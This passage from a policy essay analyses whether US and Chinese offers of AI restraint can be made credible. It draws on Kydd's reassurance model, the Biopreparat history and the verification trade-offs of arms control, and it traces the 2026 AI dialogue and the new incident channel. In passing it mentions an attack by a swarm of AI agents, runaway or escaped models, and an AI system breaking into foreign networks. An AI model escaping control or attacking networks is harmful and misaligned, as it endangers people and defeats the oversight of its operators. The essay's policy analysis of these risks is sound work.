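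Xiang's charge is only half right, because a government can seek a deal and an advantage at the same time, and many have tried to negotiate from strength. Amodei also had a reason to combine the two. If American companies slowed down and China did not, China might overtake them, and chip controls would make that less likely. Americans who fear China may accept a slowdown only with such controls. Amodei told these readers that companies could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Chinese readers could conclude from the same words that the Americans were offering to give up nothing. Anyone who argues for restraint to both Washington and Beijing in one essay will face this difficulty.

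Amodei also could not speak for his government. On the day the Foreign Ministry replied, President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Even if Beijing had wanted to accept the third step of the plan, nobody in the White House was offering it.

### Why safety talk came to look hostile

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, by ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang, describes two Chinese audiences that distrust American safety talk for different reasons. Political analysts in Beijing use company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American executives say, and many expect to find a coordinated plot against China. They tend to miss how sincere some of the Americans are and how much the Americans disagree with one another. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei supports export controls because he believes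 democracies must lead in such a powerful technology. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true.

Chinese engineers had assumed that their American counterparts shared their hopes for the technology and their business sense. They were angry to discover that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote about joining the arms race, published his post the day after Amodei's essay. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him.

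The analysts' cynicism is probably less dangerous than the engineers' anger, because someone who believes the Americans mean to dominate has a strong new reason to hurry. But Liu also gave a reason for working hard that had little to do with Amodei, which was that other companies' models would improve even if he slowed down. So although his post is good evidence of how he saw Anthropic, it is weak evidence that the essay changed DeepSeek's plans.

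Many people in China also do not share the fear behind the offer. According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, they find AI doomsday warnings remote and Western, and trust the state to shut down a rogue system. People who see little danger will look for another motive when a competitor proposes to slow down. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, draws a parallel with climate change, which Chinese policymakers now take seriously for its own sake and not merely for energy security. He argues that they need to see AI safety the same way, as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

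### China's conditions

On 30 August, two weeks before the essay, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, had set out terms for talks. Bloomberg reported that the account wanted Washington to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussion. It also wanted the two sides to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Otherwise, it argued, China would be accepting an order that American companies had helped to define.

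Amodei's essay presented a safety plan and a plan for winning the competition as one, which the account had warned against. The condition about equal rules also had some merit, because a country will struggle to persuade its rival to accept safety checks while its own president is attacking such checks at home.

Joint testing of models also raises the suspicion that it would serve espionage. To find out whether a model is dangerous, a tester has to learn what it can do and how its safeguards fail, which a spy would also want to know. The Yuyuantantian post accused Claude of covertly monitoring its users. Chinese authorities had already advised AI researchers against visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. Officials with these worries are unlikely to welcome American testers into a Chinese laboratory.

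### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, studied how rivals can overcome their suspicion of each other in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His model has two kinds of country. One wants security and would rather both sides hold back than gain a lead. The other is an exploiter, which prefers to race ahead while its rival holds back. Neither country knows which kind the other is.

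Two rival countries play two rounds, the first over something small and the second over something large. A country that only wants security risks a loss by holding back in the first round, because its rival may take advantage. A country that wants to exploit its rival runs the same risk by holding back, and also gives up an immediate gain in the hope of a larger one later. Holding back reassures the rival if it demands too much risk and sacrifice for an exploiter, but no more risk than a security-seeking country would accept.

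In a simplified version with invented numbers, only the United States makes a gesture, and China then decides whether to slow down. China thinks the United States is equally likely to be cautious or exploitative. If China slows down, it gains 10 if the United States is cautious and loses 40 if it is exploitative. If China keeps racing, it gets 0. China should therefore slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that the United States is cautious.

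A Chinese slowdown is worth 30 to a cautious America and 50 to an exploitative one, before either pays for its gesture:

| American gesture | Cost if cautious | Cost if exploitative | Who would pay to persuade China | China's belief that America is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A six-week pause | 2 | 3 | Both | 50% |
| A year's pause with inspectors | 20 | 60 | Only a cautious America | 100% |
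| Giving up frontier AI for good | 80 | 150 | Neither | Nobody makes the gesture |

The short pause fails because an exploiter would accept a loss of 3 to gain 50. Chinese officials can work this out, so they keep racing. On these numbers, a pause as short as Anthropic's in November would not change China's view of American intentions, however sincere the company might be. The inspected pause works because an exploiter would lose 10 by making it. Even if one in five exploiters made the gesture anyway, China's confidence would still rise to 83%, which is just enough.

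Suppose the exploiter expects to gain 100. It would still come out ahead after losing 60 to the inspected pause, so China can no longer learn anything from the gesture. Patell and Guest see this difficulty in a race for lasting dominance. A country can get round it by giving up the means of exploiting its rival, because that reduces what an exploiter could gain as well as adding to what it loses. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet Union that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks. Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions as the kind of signal that ended the Cold War.

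Amodei's offer did poorly by this standard. If his whole plan succeeded, China would be further behind in five years, so an America bent on dominance could have proposed it too. Anthropic made a real concession by admitting evaluators, but this gave up privacy at home and did not limit what the United States could do to China.

### The weapons Nixon gave up

A government can make a large, sincere sacrifice and still fail to convince its rival. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States kept the promise. The two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens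 of thousands of people.

Ken Alibek, who later helped run Biopreparat, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. Kydd's model helps explain why. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to them. They also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. An aggressive America would have had the same reasons to give up germ weapons, so the gesture was weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

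Moscow also had no way to check. The treaty provided for no inspections, and vaccine research, like weapons work, requires growing dangerous microbes. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI made matters worse by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports that a secret American programme continued. If so, one part of the government was undermining the reassurance that another part had offered.

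Soviet leaders may have expanded their program mainly because they saw a chance to get ahead in a field that their rival had abandoned, with suspicion of the Americans as a convenient excuse. If so, the case supports the deterrence model's prediction about greedy rivals. Nixon's decision still made the treaty possible, and it did little to weaken the United States militarily.

Inspection did eventually convince Alibek. In December 1991, 22 years after Nixon said the American weapons programme had ended, he toured its former sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that it really had. His superiors wanted a report accusing the Americans anyway, and he moved to the United States the next year.

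AI laboratories have the same problem as the vaccine researchers. A company that wants to know whether its model could help an attacker has to get the best attack it can out of the model. Even if it promises to do this only for defence, outsiders will see the same experts, computers and test results as they would in a weapons programme.

### Five ways to make restraint easier to believe

Governments and companies can make a precaution less alarming to rivals in several ways, each of which suits some of the 2025 and 2026 cases better than others.

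| Device | Where it might have helped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separating safety from denial | Amodei's September essay | Americans may accept restraint only if the controls stay |
| Sharing defensive benefits | Claude Mythos | A tool for repairs may also help attackers |
| Advance notice | The June order on Claude Fable 5 | Notice of a chip rule lets buyers stock up |
| Reciprocal limits | Any slowdown that China is asked to join | A freeze preserves the leader's advantage |
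| Outside inspection | Withheld models and training pauses | Inspectors may learn too much |

Amodei cannot separate safety from the effort to deny China chips just by leaving the controversial paragraphs out of an essay, because Chinese officials already know about the chip controls. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union so that it need not fear American interceptors. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even sell the Soviets milking machines. Washington risks the same answer if it offers to exchange safety methods in the week it tightens its chip rules. A commitment to keep a safety measure whatever happens to the chip controls would be more convincing, because Beijing could benefit from the measure without accepting the controls.

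In the case of Mythos, sharing reports of flaws in Chinese software would have helped most. The reports would have answered the question about "normal purposes" better than any statement of Anthropic's intentions, since a Chinese bank could confirm their value by fixing its systems. But the reports would not have removed the fear that the Americans were keeping other flaws for their own use.

Advance notice is easy to give, and it can remove surprise without revealing much. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The American order of 12 June, by contrast, cut off the world's access to two models in an evening. A published procedure for such orders would have made it look less arbitrary, though an official who thinks a model is about to reach foreign military intelligence will not want to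 wait. Notice is least suited to measures meant to deny China technology, because Chinese companies would buy chips before the measures took effect.

Limits that apply to both sides look fair but can favour the leader. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan abandoned the treaty in the 1930s. If the United States and China each halved their AI compute today, the United States would still have about seven times as much. China may find it easier to accept common rules of conduct, such as the same tests before every release, because these do not lock in either country's rank. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they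 release a system.

Common tests would meet two of Yuyuantantian's demands, equal treatment and jointly written rules. They would also reveal less than an unusual delay for one model. They look like the most practical reciprocal limit for now, although a laboratory could pass them and still race.

### When inspection reveals too much

Inspection would resolve most doubts about whether a rival is keeping its word, but countries rarely accept it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this as a trade-off. A deal needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but that transparency may also show an enemy where and how to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, both will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

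They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over two centuries.

A deal can fail even when neither side intends to cheat, as another invented example shows. Suppose a country gains 30 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. It can expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of being caught is above 60%. Suppose also that this chance equals the share of the country's laboratories that inspectors can see, and that full access would expose secrets worth 40, with partial access exposing proportionally less. If the deal is worth 20 to the country, it can let inspectors see at most half of its laboratories. This is less than the inspectors need, so no agreement is possible.

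AI makes restraint harder to verify and inspection riskier. A data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to look closely to tell the difference. They may then see methods that their own country's laboratories could copy within weeks, and weaknesses that a saboteur could use. Anthropic would not let even METR, a friendly American nonprofit, publish most of its best evidence, and a Chinese inspector would be much less welcome. China would probably be as protective, since its authorities have discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

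Better inspection methods can sometimes make a deal possible. In 2004 Brazil refused to let international nuclear inspectors see its uranium centrifuges, saying it had to protect their design. The two sides settled on checks that left the machines covered but let inspectors track the uranium going in and out. For AI, the equivalent would be a way to confirm how much computing a training run used, or that it had stopped, without reading the developer's code. In the numerical example, if a method caught cheating 70% of the time and exposed a quarter of the secrets, the country would lose 10 but could make a deal worth 20.

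Chip tracking could help make offers of restraint believable, but China has already treated the idea as a back door for the Americans. It would be more likely to accept devices that both sides designed and checked than ones that Washington required.

Another approach is to limit only what outsiders can detect. In talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, the Americans reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviets, who suspected spying, would allow no more than two or three. In 1963 the two sides gave up on inspections and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but underground testing continued.

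Satellites can find large AI data centres but cannot measure them precisely. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lowest. If a treaty set a cap in the middle of that range, nobody could tell from the satellite images whether Huawei was complying. Like the test ban, an AI agreement that relied on satellites would have to leave much unregulated, including how a laboratory uses its chips.

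### Alarm that led to talks

An alarming capability can also bring rivals together. The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular talks followed. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 gave both a new reason to worry, and China announced a dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place during trade talks in September. Less than two weeks earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had complained of fearmongering.

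During Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on what to call the subject, so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

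Mythos probably helped, but there were other causes. The trade truce would have brought the same officials together anyway, and the AI session was part of the trade talks. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents over the summer also alarmed both sides. An incident channel is better suited to runaway agents, where a quick warning matters, than to a withheld model like Mythos, which stays on its owner's servers.

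The episode counts against a strong version of the spiral, in which every frightening announcement drives rivals further apart. It is weaker evidence that alarm produces restraint, because neither side agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same. He and Beijing had both rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, but they could agree on a hotline because it limited neither of them.

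### An incident channel without rules

The channel addresses accidents, which can happen whatever either side intends. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks by mistake, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. A country does not have to prove that it is cautious for the channel to work, because even an exploiter, in Kydd's terms, would want to avoid a war started by a software failure.

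As of 17 November, the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such details can determine whether a warning works. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

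In early October, the account Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天) published a more detailed agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also proposed giving more countries a say. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that the two countries had left specific problems for November because they had very little time in September.

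A government that uses an AI hotline to report an escaped model also reveals that one of its laboratories has built something able to escape. Missile hotlines mostly do not have this problem. If reporting is voluntary, a government may keep quiet to avoid revealing its capabilities. A fixed rule that both sides must report every incident above an agreed threshold within a set time would help, because each report would then reveal less about what the sender thinks it has. It would still disclose the incident itself, so each government would have some reason to hide the worst ones.

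### What happened in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the US-China dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. These plans overlap with what Abiri proposes and with some of what Yuyuantantian asked for. Exchanging test methods exposes far less than letting foreigners test the models.

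Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

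By Kydd's standard, the pledge is also little evidence of goodwill, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war without him, whatever he intends towards the other. It could still be useful if it gives both armed forces a common rule to plan around. Bessent himself treated the pledge as separate from the competition with China, and in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

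EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on basic safeguards, but neither government is known to have published any.

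It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, the caption above Abiri's article still described the next round as set for that month. If officials did hold it, alongside the summit or later, they had not made any results public by 5 December. The questions about staffing, thresholds and responses therefore remain open. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
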